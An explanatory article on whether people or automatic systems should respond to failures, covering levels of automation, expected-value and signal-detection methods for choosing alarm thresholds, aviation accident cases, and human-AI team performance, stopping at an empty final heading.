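# Who should respond when something fails, a person or an automatic system?

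## What does it mean to hand a failure to a person or to a machine?

Function allocation is the study, in engineering and psychology, of which jobs in a system people should do and which machines should do. Responding to failures is one of those jobs. When an engine loses power, a pipe bursts or a computer service stops working, a person or an automatic system has to notice and act, and designers usually decide which in advance. Much of the research comes from aviation, but the same choice arises in nuclear control rooms, on ships and in cars.

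An engine failure during takeoff shows what the choice between a person and a machine involves. The crew can either brake to a stop on the runway or carry on, climb away on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop below a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions, and to go once the aircraft has reached it. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, puts the time available to the pilots at one or two seconds. In that time they must recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it warrants stopping and start to pull back the throttles. This is a very small time budget, meaning the interval between the first sign of a failure and the last moment when a response can still work.

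The pilots may also have poor evidence. The sensor can give a false alert, and a blown tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms much like those of a failed engine. Even a correct "engine failure" message needs interpreting, because the right response is to stop before V1 but to continue the takeoff after it. Inagaki notes that pilots sometimes get this wrong.

### The steps of handling a failure

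Responding to a failure takes four steps: detecting that something is wrong, diagnosing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people notice failures, describes a 1976 scheme by Curry and Gai that has only three (detection, identification and corrective action). The number of steps matters less than the fact that a person can succeed at one and fail at the next. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron also describes, Vreuls and colleagues made the autopilot fail during the approach to landing. Some pilots misidentified the axis of the failure (pitch instead of roll, for example), some disengaged the wrong axis, and some switched off the whole autopilot.

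Each step can go to a person or to a machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four functions that designers can automate to different extents: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. These match the four steps fairly well, though diagnosis in particular is partly analysis and partly a decision.

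Seen this way, the engine failure is already a mixed case, because sensors detect it and pilots respond. The machine also controls what the pilots hear. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after V1, even though the sensors have detected the fire. The designers judged that an earlier alarm could do more harm than good.

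The airliner system that warns of mid-air collisions divides the work at a later point. It shows the split clearly, although a collision course is not a failure of the aircraft. The system detects the other aircraft, predicts the conflict and selects a manoeuvre, such as a climb, but it cannot fly the manoeuvre. The pilots should begin it within five seconds, though they may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong.

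Leaving only the last step to people is not always safe either. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, reacted immediately to a ground-proximity alert but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the brakes whenever the pilot applies maximum thrust could have prevented the crash, since hardly anyone would want both at once.

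### Levels of automation

Handing over a step is also a matter of degree. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in 1978. A simplified later version is roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
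| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

The important levels for failures are 5, 6 and 7, which differ in what happens when the person does nothing. At level 5 the machine waits. At level 6 it acts when the time for a veto runs out. At level 7 it acts without waiting, and the person finds out afterwards. Many in the field hold that a person must always keep the final authority, a principle called human-centred automation. Inagaki places the limit of this principle at level 5.

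It is hard to say which of the three is best, even for a single task. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the response to a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear reactor, which includes shutting off the coolant flow at a particular pipe. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish that job, while level 7 put the least mental workload on the operator. No real operators took part, so these results depend on how well the model represents them. Jamieson and Skraaning are wary of this kind of model in general. They suspect such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and point to a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. If they are right, the scale is still convenient for describing a design, but designers could not use it to predict how well people will perform.

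### Misses and false alarms

Whoever or whatever does the detecting, there are four possible outcomes.

| | There is a failure | There is no failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm or response** | Correct detection | False alarm |
| **No alarm or response** | Miss | Correct silence |

A miss is a real failure that no person or machine detects, or that gets no response in time. A false alarm is a warning or a response when there is no failure. On the runway, a miss could mean continuing a takeoff that the crew should have abandoned, and a false alarm could mean braking hard from high speed with two good engines. An engine failure that the pilot correctly identifies three seconds too late is effectively a miss. The table simplifies the process, since it has no cell for someone who notices a real failure but responds to the wrong one.

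Every detector, human or automatic, has a threshold, which is the amount of evidence it needs before it reports a failure. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The best threshold depends on how likely failures are and how good or bad each of the four possible outcomes is: a hit, a miss, a false alarm, or a correct rejection. The expected-value method of choosing who should respond is based on the same factors.

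Moving from level 5 to level 6 of automation changes which error a distracted person causes. At level 5, the machine acts only if the person approves, so a real failure goes unhandled when they don't answer. At level 6, the machine acts unless the person vetoes the action, so it handles the real failure but also acts on false alarms that an attentive person would have vetoed.

### System failure and automation failure

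A system failure is a fault in the thing under control, such as an engine or a pipe. An automation failure is a fault, error or unsuitable action of the automatic system that detects or handles failures. The two are often hard to separate in accidents, and *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) includes some good examples.

In February 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost power in its rightmost engine near California, at the end of a tiring flight from Taipei. The uneven thrust began to roll the aircraft right, and the autopilot compensated by rolling left. The pilot, who had his hands off the controls while diagnosing the problem, did not notice the few signs of this: a turned control wheel, a sideslip and falling speed. Eventually the autopilot reached its limit, and the aircraft pitched down and rolled. The pilot took manual control,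 recovered at 9,500 feet and landed safely in San Francisco. The autopilot had worked as designed, but by compensating for the engine failure it hid the seriousness of the problem from the one person who could have dealt with it earlier.

The 1972 crash of a Lockheed L-1011 in the Florida Everglades is harder to classify. The whole crew was busy with a faulty landing-gear indicator light, and none of them realised that someone had accidentally switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. The aircraft slowly descended into the swamp. The autopilot was not broken, but it was no longer holding altitude as the crew expected. Sheridan and Nadler put much of the blame on the weak signal that altitude hold had disengaged.

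System failures and automation failures put a person in different positions. In a system failure, the person and the automation may both have a chance to catch the fault, so it makes sense to ask which is better at it. In an automation failure, the person is the backup and may have been doing very little until then.

Experiments do not always separate failures of the automation from failures of the system it controls, and the results are confusing. Gawron set out to review how people detect malfunctions in an automated system they are monitoring, but only some of the experiments fit that description. In the 1968 study by Vreuls and colleagues, the autopilot failed, and pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which it went dead and 5 of 216 in which it slowly drifted off. In the 1978 study by Kessel and Wickens, people followed a moving target with a joystick, and the fault was a sudden change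 in how the controlled object behaved, which is a system failure. People steering by hand noticed it faster and more accurately than people watching an automatic system steer. A year earlier, Ephrath and Curry had found nearly the opposite with 15 professional pilots landing in a simulator with no visibility. The pilots missed faults only on an axis they were flying by hand.

Gawron attributes the conflict to the difficulty of the task. She finds plausible Rouse's suggestion that controlling by hand helps when it provides useful cues and leaves attention to spare, and hurts when it merely adds work. This could well explain why Kessel and Wickens disagree with Ephrath and Curry. But the studies as a whole are still not comparable, so an average over them would not tell a designer how often people notice a broken engine or a broken autopilot. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to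 Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that vague definitions have left researchers unsure which failures are suitable for testing predictions about people. How broadly to define "automation failure" remains in dispute.

### The Fitts list

The best-known attempt to divide work between people and machines is a list in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951). A group of ten psychologists led by Fitts drew it up while planning research for American air traffic control. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding quickly and with force, doing routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

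The group cited measurements in which pilots recovering an aircraft by instruments took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls. The experimenters had first blindfolded and disoriented these pilots, so the figure is not a fair estimate for an alert crew on a runway. Still, a delay that long would use up most or all of the time available in the takeoff case. But the group also thought that an experienced controller facing a new kind of emergency could draw on similar past ones, which no machine of the day could do.

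Price and Sharit both objected that the list is too general and does not specify how much faster the machine is, how much better the person's judgment is, or under what conditions. Sheridan added that the data needed to apply it depend on context and mostly do not exist. Following an older argument by Jordan, he wanted to keep the facts about what people and machines each do well but stop treating them as competitors, since they complement each other. Some entries are also out of date, such as the human advantage in storing large amounts of information. The group itself wrote of "present-day machines", said that it could not foresee what later ones would do, and asked for much more specific data.

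Inagaki objects that an advantage that holds in general may not hold at the moment of the failure, because people get tired and may struggle under time pressure with tasks they normally do well. He concludes that designers should ask who does what *and when*, and should allow trading of control, in which responsibility for a function passes between person and machine as the situation changes. In his model of the takeoff decision, authority moves from the pilot to the computer as the aircraft approaches V1.

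The list's logic still underlies a common rule of thumb that automation should handle time-critical failures and people should handle most others. Urgent failures need a fast response, while slower ones leave room for judgment. Both parts of the rule are open to question. A machine is better suited to failures that leave little time, but then nobody has time to notice if it is responding to a false alarm. Giving slower failures to people assumes that they are fit to handle them. Fitts and his colleagues doubted this because they thought people were poor monitors who became bored and inattentive and sometimes fell asleep, and that nobody could make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having followed the situation for some time beforehand. A person who has not followed the situation is now called "out of the loop".

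## How can one calculate who should respond?

The Fitts list gives reasons to prefer a person or a machine, but no way to weigh them when they conflict. In a common conflict, the machine catches more failures than the person but also raises more false alarms. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a simple criterion for such cases based on expected value, the average result of a choice over many occasions. To apply it, a designer estimates how often the person and the machine each miss failures and raise false alarms. The designer also needs the base rate of failures and the value of each possible outcome, which are the same whoever responds.

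### The expected-value criterion

Take any detector, human or automatic. A failure is present on a share *p* of all occasions. On those occasions the detector misses it with probability *m* and otherwise catches it (a "hit"). On the other occasions there is nothing to find, and the detector raises a false alarm with probability *f* and otherwise stays silent. Each of the four outcomes has a value, which can be negative. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives the expected value per occasion:

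expected value = *p* × [(1 − *m*) × value of a hit + *m* × value of a miss] + (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *f*) × value of correct silence + *f* × value of a false alarm]

A perfect detector would never miss and never raise a false alarm. Every real detector falls short of it by an amount that is easier to work with:

expected cost = *p* × *m* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

Here *M* is how much worse a miss is than a hit, and *F* is how much worse a false alarm is than correct silence. *M* is usually less than the total damage from a missed failure, because a failure does some damage even when someone catches it. An engine failure that the crew handles perfectly still ends in an abandoned takeoff or an emergency landing.

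Now let *m*₁ and *f*₁ be the person's error probabilities, and *m*₂ and *f*₂ the machine's. The two have the same expected cost when

*p* × (*m*₁ − *m*₂) × *M* = (1 − *p*) × (*f*₂ − *f*₁) × *F*

The left side is the average loss from the person's extra misses, and the right side is the average loss from the machine's extra false alarms. The machine should respond if the left side is larger, and the person should respond if the right side is larger.

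### A worked example

Suppose a failure is present on 1 occasion in 1,000, and a miss causes a loss of 10,000 and a false alarm a loss of 10, in any unit. The person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when nothing is wrong. The machine misses only 2% of failures but raises a false alarm on 5% of the occasions when nothing is wrong.

| | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Expected cost per occasion |
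|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.001 × 0.20 × 10,000 = 2.00 | 0.999 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 | 2.10 |
| Machine | 0.001 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 0.20 | 0.999 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 | 0.70 |

The machine costs a third as much as the person, even though about 98% of its alarms would be false. But if each false alarm cost 100 instead of 10, the person would cost 3.00 and the machine 5.20, so the person should respond. The choice changes when a false alarm costs about 45, even if the person and the machine perform as before. A false alarm that makes someone glance at a gauge might cost 10, while one that shuts down a production line could easily cost more than 45.

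The same equation gives a break-even base rate. With false alarms at 10, the machine is the better choice when failures occur on more than about 1 in 4,500 occasions.

A third option is to have no detector and never respond, which would cost 10 per occasion here because every failure would be a miss. The machine is worse than this option once a false alarm costs more than about 196, and the person is worse once it costs more than about 800.

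### Cases that need little calculation

If one party misses failures less often and also raises fewer false alarms, it is the better choice regardless of how bad each kind of error is or how often failures occur. The calculation is needed only when each party is better on one kind of error.

As failures become rarer while the consequences of each error stay the same, the party with fewer false alarms eventually becomes the better choice, because there are fewer failures to miss. Increasing the harm from each miss has the opposite effect. Many dangerous failures are both very rare and very harmful, so the two effects oppose each other. The choice depends roughly on the base rate multiplied by the harm from a miss, so if failures are ten times rarer and each miss is ten times as harmful, the answer hardly changes. This product can be very hard to estimate for a disaster that has never happened.

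### Criteria other than expected value

A certain loss of 10 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 have the same expected value, but many people would not consider them equally bad, particularly if the larger loss includes deaths. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria for choosing between a person and an automatic system.

One well-known alternative is to minimise the worst outcome. Applied literally, this is not much help in the worked example, because the worst outcome is a miss costing 10,000 and both the person and the machine can miss. Only a system that responds on every occasion would rule out a miss. A more usable version compares average costs under the worst conditions, which here means assuming that a failure is always present. The person's average cost would then be 2,000 and the machine's 200, so the machine should respond, even when false alarms cost 100 and the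 person has the lower expected cost. The drawback is that a designer who plans for constant failures must accept many false alarms in practice.

A less extreme approach is to minimise regret, which is how much more the chosen option costs than the best option in hindsight. Suppose false alarms cost 100 and the designer knows only that the base rate of failures lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, choosing the machine costs 3.82 more per occasion than choosing the person. If it is 1 in 100, choosing the person costs 14.04 more. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours the machine.

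A designer could also set a limit on misses, say 5%, and choose the option under that limit that raises the fewest false alarms. In the example, only the machine stays under the limit. This method avoids putting a price on a death, though whoever sets the limit makes much the same judgment less openly.

None of these criteria includes the effect on the person doing the job. In Furukawa and colleagues' reactor simulation, described earlier, the best level of automation for speed differed from the best level for workload. Goodrich and Boer (2000), in *Designing Human-Centered Automation*, likewise treat the choice between assisting and replacing a person as a problem with several attributes, including the operator's own goals and preferences. The expected-value formula can't determine how to trade one attribute against another, so somebody has to decide.

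### Using both

Many systems use a person and a machine together. The simplest ways to combine them are to respond if either reports a failure or only if both do. If their errors are independent (the machine is no more likely to err when the person does), the figures for the worked example are as follows.

| | Misses | False alarms | Expected cost, false alarm = 10 | Expected cost, false alarm = 100 |
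|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% | 1% | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| Machine alone | 2% | 5% | 0.70 | 5.20 |
| Respond if either reports a failure | 0.4% | 5.95% | 0.63 | 5.98 |
| Respond only if both do | 21.6% | 0.05% | 2.16 | 2.21 |

When false alarms have minor consequences, responding if either the person or the machine signals a failure is slightly better than relying on the machine alone. When false alarms have serious consequences, responding only if both signal a failure is better than relying on the person alone. The first rule misses fewer failures but causes more false alarms, and the second does the reverse, so the wrong rule can be worse than not combining the two signals.

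Both rules throw away information, because a detector that is nearly certain counts the same as one that is barely persuaded. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how well an observer distinguishes a signal from noise, shows how much better a combination could do. It measures a detector's sensitivity by a number called *d′* ("d-prime"): the distance, in standard deviations, between the evidence the detector typically gets when there is a failure and when there is none. Zero is no better than guessing and 5 is nearly perfect. The person in the example has a *d′* of about 3.2 and the machine about 3.7. If they judge independently, and someone adds up their evidence with more weight on the more sensitive one, the sensitivity of the pair is

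*d′* of the pair = √(*d′* of the person² + *d′* of the machine²)

which is about 4.9. With false alarms at 10 and the best possible threshold, the pair would cost about 0.15 per occasion. The machine alone, at its own best threshold, would cost 0.64.

The alarm threshold that is best for an automatic monitor alone is generally not the best one for the monitor and a person working together. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person who checks a process when an automatic monitor raises an alert. Both receive noisy and partly overlapping information. Designers usually set the threshold to optimise the monitor's own detections and false alarms. In the model, this did not maximise the performance of the whole system, which depended heavily on how the threshold interacted with the person's way of monitoring. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could make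 large gains by considering the operator's workload when they set the threshold.

Combining the two doesn't mean that the person contributes much. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, calculated the person's share in the final action, using an automatic weapon that classifies targets as their example. In their model an ideal operator uses two thresholds, a lower one after the machine reports a target and a higher one after it reports none. The person's share is the proportion of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's report is known:

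person's share = *H*(action, given the machine's report) ÷ *H*(action)

*H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A share of 0 means that the machine's report completely determines what happens, and a share of 1 means that the report has no influence. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the share falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. Douer and Meyer call this share causal responsibility, which is different from legal or moral blame. It also doesn't measure usefulness, since someone who ignored the machine and guessed would have a share of 1.

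A person can therefore have the final say and still make no difference. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the model to a control-room operator who receives an alert that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Checking an empty container costs 750 shekels, and starting to clean one that still holds milk costs 5,040. The alert is so reliable that when the operator agrees with it, the chance of the container being empty is 99.997%. Checking would then waste almost 750 shekels on average, while cleaning without checking would lose less than one shekel on average. The operator should start cleaning even when suspecting a false alarm, so the operator's share of responsibility is zero. At these costs, checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of the container being empty were below about 87%.

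### Why pairs rarely reach the theoretical gain

People generally don't combine their own judgment with a machine's nearly as well as the theory allows. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked just over 100 people to decide whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image, sometimes with an automatic aid that was right 93% of the time. The participants knew the aid's accuracy and received feedback after every answer. The aid raised their average sensitivity (*d′*) by 0.54. This left them 1.00 below the ideal combination and 0.29 below what they would have achieved by following whichever partner was more sensitive, usually the aid. They still did somewhat better than if they had settled every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin.

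In two of the three experiments the aid also reported how strong its evidence was, but this made no detectable difference. A scoring system that rewarded correct answers made no detectable difference either. Bartlett and McCarley tentatively concluded that participants moved their thresholds towards the aid's advice, but not far enough. A 45-minute task with coloured dots is very different from work in a control room, where failures are rare and mistakes matter. But it was also a fairly easy test of how well people use an aid, since the participants knew exactly how good the aid was, which operators often don't.

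Better information about the machine's confidence may help in some tasks. In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), all the AI advisers were right 66% of the time, but the confidence of some was a better guide to whether they were right. People who worked with these more informative advisers were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgment.

Wider research on people working with AI shows a similar shortfall. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pairs did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. The same team's 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI and so probably closer to alarm systems, found a loss of 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights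 that, in those 2024 results, combining the two gained 0.46 when the person was the stronger partner and lost 0.54 when the AI was. If this carries over to detecting failures, adding a person would tend to make results worse when the machine is clearly better.

The results in both analyses vary widely between experiments, and few of the tasks resemble an engine failure. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the idea of letting a machine detect a failure and a person diagnose it. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

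Even people who used the machine's advice perfectly would gain less from it if they made the same mistakes as the machine. The table above assumes that the person catches 80% of the failures that the machine misses. The true share may be lower, because those failures may have faint or misleading symptoms, and the person and the machine may rely on the same faulty sensor. In the worked example, with false alarms at 10, responding to either report is better than using the machine alone only if the person catches about half or more of the failures that the machine misses, because otherwise the person's extra false alarms outweigh the benefit of the extra detections.

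Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, consider more generally rules that combine two answers using only the answers and how confident each partner is. In their model, no such rule can beat the better partner once the correlation between their errors passes a certain limit. Settling disagreements at random is worse still, since it gives only the average of the two accuracies. Their simple formula for the limit is a good approximation only when the partners do little better than guessing, so it wouldn't give a usable figure for a good alarm. The model also leaves out discussion, in which two partners can reach an answer neither had at first.

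### How far to trust the calculation

The error probabilities are hard to estimate when failures are rare. If a real failure occurs on 1 in 1,000 occasions, a designer needs about 50,000 occasions to see 50 failures. Even if the machine caught all 50, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. Simulated failures are quicker to collect, but people who expect a failure may well be better at noticing it.

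A rough estimate is often good enough. With false alarms at 10, the machine in the worked example would remain the better choice until its miss rate reached about 16%, eight times the assumed figure. With false alarms at 40, close to the break-even point, a miss rate of 4% would make a person the better choice. Before paying to measure any of these numbers precisely, a designer should therefore work out how much it would have to change to reverse the choice.

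A person's miss rate depends partly on the equipment. Sheridan and Nadler reviewed 37 cases and traced nearly all of them to poor design rather than random human or machine failure. In one, about twenty years after the Everglades crash, the crew of an Airbus A300 off the Florida coast did not realise that the autothrottle was no longer controlling their speed. The main signs were an indicator that changed from green to amber and a button light that went out. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed the pilots had set, and stalled. The same pilots would probably have noticed much sooner if they had been given a flashing or audible warning that they had to cancel, as in other aircraft. Sheridan and Nadler were looking for failures in how people and automation work together, so their cases don't show how common such failures are. They do show that when a designer compares a machine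 with a person, the person's performance may reflect a bad display.

People may also disagree about how bad each error is. In the worked example, a plant manager who puts a false alarm at 100 and a safety inspector who puts it at 10 would make opposite choices even if they agreed on every fact about the detectors. Such disagreements also affect how much an operator should rely on a machine. Douer and Meyer considered a machine three times as sensitive as its operator. When the two used similar thresholds, the operator's share in the outcome was below 10%. When their thresholds differed more than tenfold, because the designers and the operator valued the outcomes very differently, it rose to 40–50%. Relying less on the better detector is rational in that case because its threshold reflects someone else's priorities.

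Expected losses also change while the system is running. In Inagaki's takeoff model, the expected loss after an alert depends on the aircraft's speed, so no single answer holds for the whole takeoff. Douer and Meyer's model leaves out time, so it gives the same share of responsibility to an operator who must approve each action and to one who can only veto it.

Finally, the calculation assumes that a person behaves the same way after the machine is installed as before. People usually don't, because they adjust to both the alarms and their absence. So a person's 20% miss rate when working alone is a poor guide to their miss rate with an alarm.

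The formula still applies in this case, because Sheridan and Parasuraman's method can also compare different modes of automation. A designer can treat each arrangement, such as a person working with an alarm or a machine with a human veto, as a single detector and measure how often the whole arrangement misses failures and raises false alarms. Those figures already include the shared errors and changes in behaviour that appear during the test. However, the designer has to build each arrangement, or a realistic simulator of it, before comparing them.

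## Where should the threshold be set when real failures are rare?

In the worked example, the machine had fixed error rates of 2% misses and 5% false alarms. A designer can adjust both rates by moving the threshold, without changing the sensors or the software behind them. The best setting depends heavily on how rare the failures are.

### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

Signal detection theory treats everything a detector measures as a single quantity, the amount of evidence for a failure. Failures tend to produce more evidence than normal operation does, but the two can overlap. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give a simplified example of a test for glaucoma, an eye disease. Normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes have pressures from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Engine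 vibration would pose the same problem if rough air could shake a sound engine as much as an early fault does.

The threshold is a point on this scale. Lowering it catches more failures that give weak evidence, but it also flags more normal readings that happen to be high. Moving the threshold doesn't change the detector's sensitivity (*d′*). The table shows how the machine in the example, with its *d′* of 3.7, would perform at five thresholds, assuming that normal and failure readings follow bell curves of equal width and that a failure is present on 1 occasion in 1,000.

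| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 20% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| As in the example | 5% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Higher | 1% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| High | 0.1% | 27% | 42% |
| Very high | 0.01% | 51% | 83% |

Engineers often plot the share of failures caught against the share of normal cases that trigger a false alarm, which gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Changing the threshold moves a detector along its curve, but raising the curve takes a better detector.

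### The best threshold

Take a reading that lies exactly on the threshold, and let *S* be how many times more likely that reading is when there is a failure than when there is none. Responding to such readings gains *M* each time there is a failure and loses *F* each time there isn't, where *M* and *F* are the costs of a miss and a false alarm as before. The gains and losses balance when

best *S* = [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × [*F* ÷ *M*]

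Swets and colleagues trace this formula to a 1954 paper on detecting electronic signals. The threshold rises as failures get rarer, because the first bracket gets larger, and falls as misses get worse, because the second gets smaller. An equivalent rule is to respond whenever the probability of a failure, given the evidence, is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

In the example, with false alarms at 10, the two brackets almost cancel and *S* is about 1. The machine should then miss about 3.2% of real failures and raise a false alarm on about 3.2% of the occasions when nothing is wrong. A designer who considered only the harm from a miss and forgot the base rate would choose an *S* of 0.001. The alarm would then sound on half the occasions when nothing was wrong, and the expected cost would be about eight times higher.

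Moving the threshold can change who should respond. The earlier comparison favoured the person when a false alarm cost 100. But at its best threshold for that cost, the machine would miss 11% of failures, raise false alarms on 0.7% of the other occasions and cost 1.77, against 3.00 for the person. Adjusting the person's threshold wouldn't close the gap, because it is already close to the best one. Comparing the two at the machine's factory setting can therefore lead someone to reject a machine that only needed retuning.

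A person's threshold is much harder to set than an automatic system's. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with electric currents. Their false alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Swets and colleagues saw no sign that anyone was controlling the thresholds. Average accuracy also varied greatly from base to base, so the technicians differed in sensitivity as well.

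Machines can have badly chosen thresholds too. Manufacturers chose the thresholds for HIV blood tests to screen donated blood, and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. The infection rate ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the costs were the same everywhere, the best *S* would range from about 3,000 down to about 1.

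### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

The share of alarms that are true is the alarm's predictive value. It follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

predictive value = *p* × (1 − *m*) ÷ [*p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

In a million occasions there are 1,000 failures, of which the machine catches 980. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 999,000 occasions with no failure, or 49,950. So 980 of the 50,930 alarms are true, which is about 1.9%.

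Catching the last 20 failures would raise the share of alarms that are true only to 2.0%. That share depends mainly on how the false alarm rate compares with the base rate of failures. For half of the alarms to be true, the machine could raise false alarms on only about 0.1% of occasions, roughly as often as failures occur. Doing this while missing only 2% of failures would require a *d′* of about 5.2, which is nearly perfect detection. With its present *d′* of 3.7, the machine would have to miss more than a quarter of failures to get close to a 50% share of true alarms.

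Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, pointed out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings, because the dangers are so rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, wrote that cheap, reliable radars and accurate algorithms for particular types of crash were becoming available for cars, but that perfect detection was still difficult in practice. When detection is imperfect and real collisions are rare, a designer who wants very few misses has to accept many false alarms.

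The most extreme case that Swets and colleagues mention is a detector for plastic explosives in luggage, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered in the 1980s. It would have caught 95% of bombs and raised false alarms on 5% of other bags, with an estimated five million false alarms for each real bomb. That ratio implies about one bomb in 95 million bags.

An alarm that is usually false is still informative. In the worked example, an alarm raises the probability of a failure from 0.1% to 1.9%, and silence lowers it to about 1 in 47,000. With the loss from a false alarm set at 10, a response is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, so the person should act on every alarm. However, people tend to respond slowly or not at all to alarms that are usually wrong (the cry-wolf effect).

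### Why designers set thresholds low

Designers usually choose a low threshold because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. This is often called the fail-safe approach. Buyers' requirements can also lead to low thresholds. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate without mentioning false alarms, and manufacturers complied.

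The approach is sensible if the designer has accounted for all the harm a false alarm can do, which is easy to underestimate. For instance, one aircraft circling a busy airport because of a wind-shear alarm can put extra strain on the controllers for several hours.

Some experimental evidence favours low thresholds. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a steering task while watching for approaching aircraft with an imperfect alert. The pilots detected conflicts more accurately and steered better when the alert gave four false alarms for every miss than when it gave equal numbers of each. But more than half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course, so about 70% of the alerts were true even at the low threshold. The result is therefore weak evidence about an alarm that is true 2% of the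 time. In four dissertation experiments, Colcombe found that aids with higher false alarm rates made people worse at their other task, so the question is unsettled even when the events are common.

### Looking further ahead

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond, and designers can gain time by making the detector predict further ahead. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, explains that an earlier collision warning in a car gives the driver more time to identify and avoid the hazard, but is also more likely to be unnecessary, either because the sensor was wrong or because the danger passes.

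A longer look-ahead reduces sensitivity, so moving the threshold can't make up for the loss. If predicting further ahead cut the *d′* of the machine in the example from 3.7 to 2.7, keeping misses at 2% would raise false alarms from 5% to about 26% of occasions, and only about 0.4% of alarms would be true.

American air traffic controllers have used two tools that warn when aircraft are predicted to come too close together. The tools balance early warning against false alerts differently. Conflict Alert projects each aircraft's current speed and heading two or three minutes ahead. Conflict Probe also uses flight plans and can predict conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. This helps controllers plan, but they generally believe it gives too many false alerts.

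Even the short warnings may be longer than necessary. In terminal airspace, around airports, Conflict Alert looked 40 seconds ahead, and a preliminary field study in 2018 suggested that 30 or 35 seconds might cut unnecessary alerts without compromising safety. According to FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs*, the agency then ran an eight-week simulation with controllers because it had no hard data to base a change on. The right figure depends on how long controllers take to notice and resolve a conflict, so an engineer can't derive it from the radar alone.

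The right threshold also depends on the purpose of the alert. EUROCONTROL's *Model-based performance evaluation of STCA operations* (2010) compared several settings of a similar European system. Settings designed mainly to prevent collisions gave far fewer alerts in mild encounters than settings also designed to keep aircraft at their required separation. Alert rates were similar in the most severe encounters, so the extra alerts mostly served to maintain separation.

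Better information can soften the trade-off. In simulations, a terminal alerting system that could use some data on where aircraft intended to go produced less than half as many alerts as Conflict Alert about aircraft not under the controllers' direction (Tang, 2014). The system can also delay an alert when waiting is safe. *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, by Winder and Kuchar, develops a method that considers later chances to alert when deciding whether to alert now. Weak evidence doesn't justify an alert if the next radar update will clarify the situation and still leave time to act, but the same evidence may justify one as time runs out.

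### Measuring the accuracy of conflict alerts

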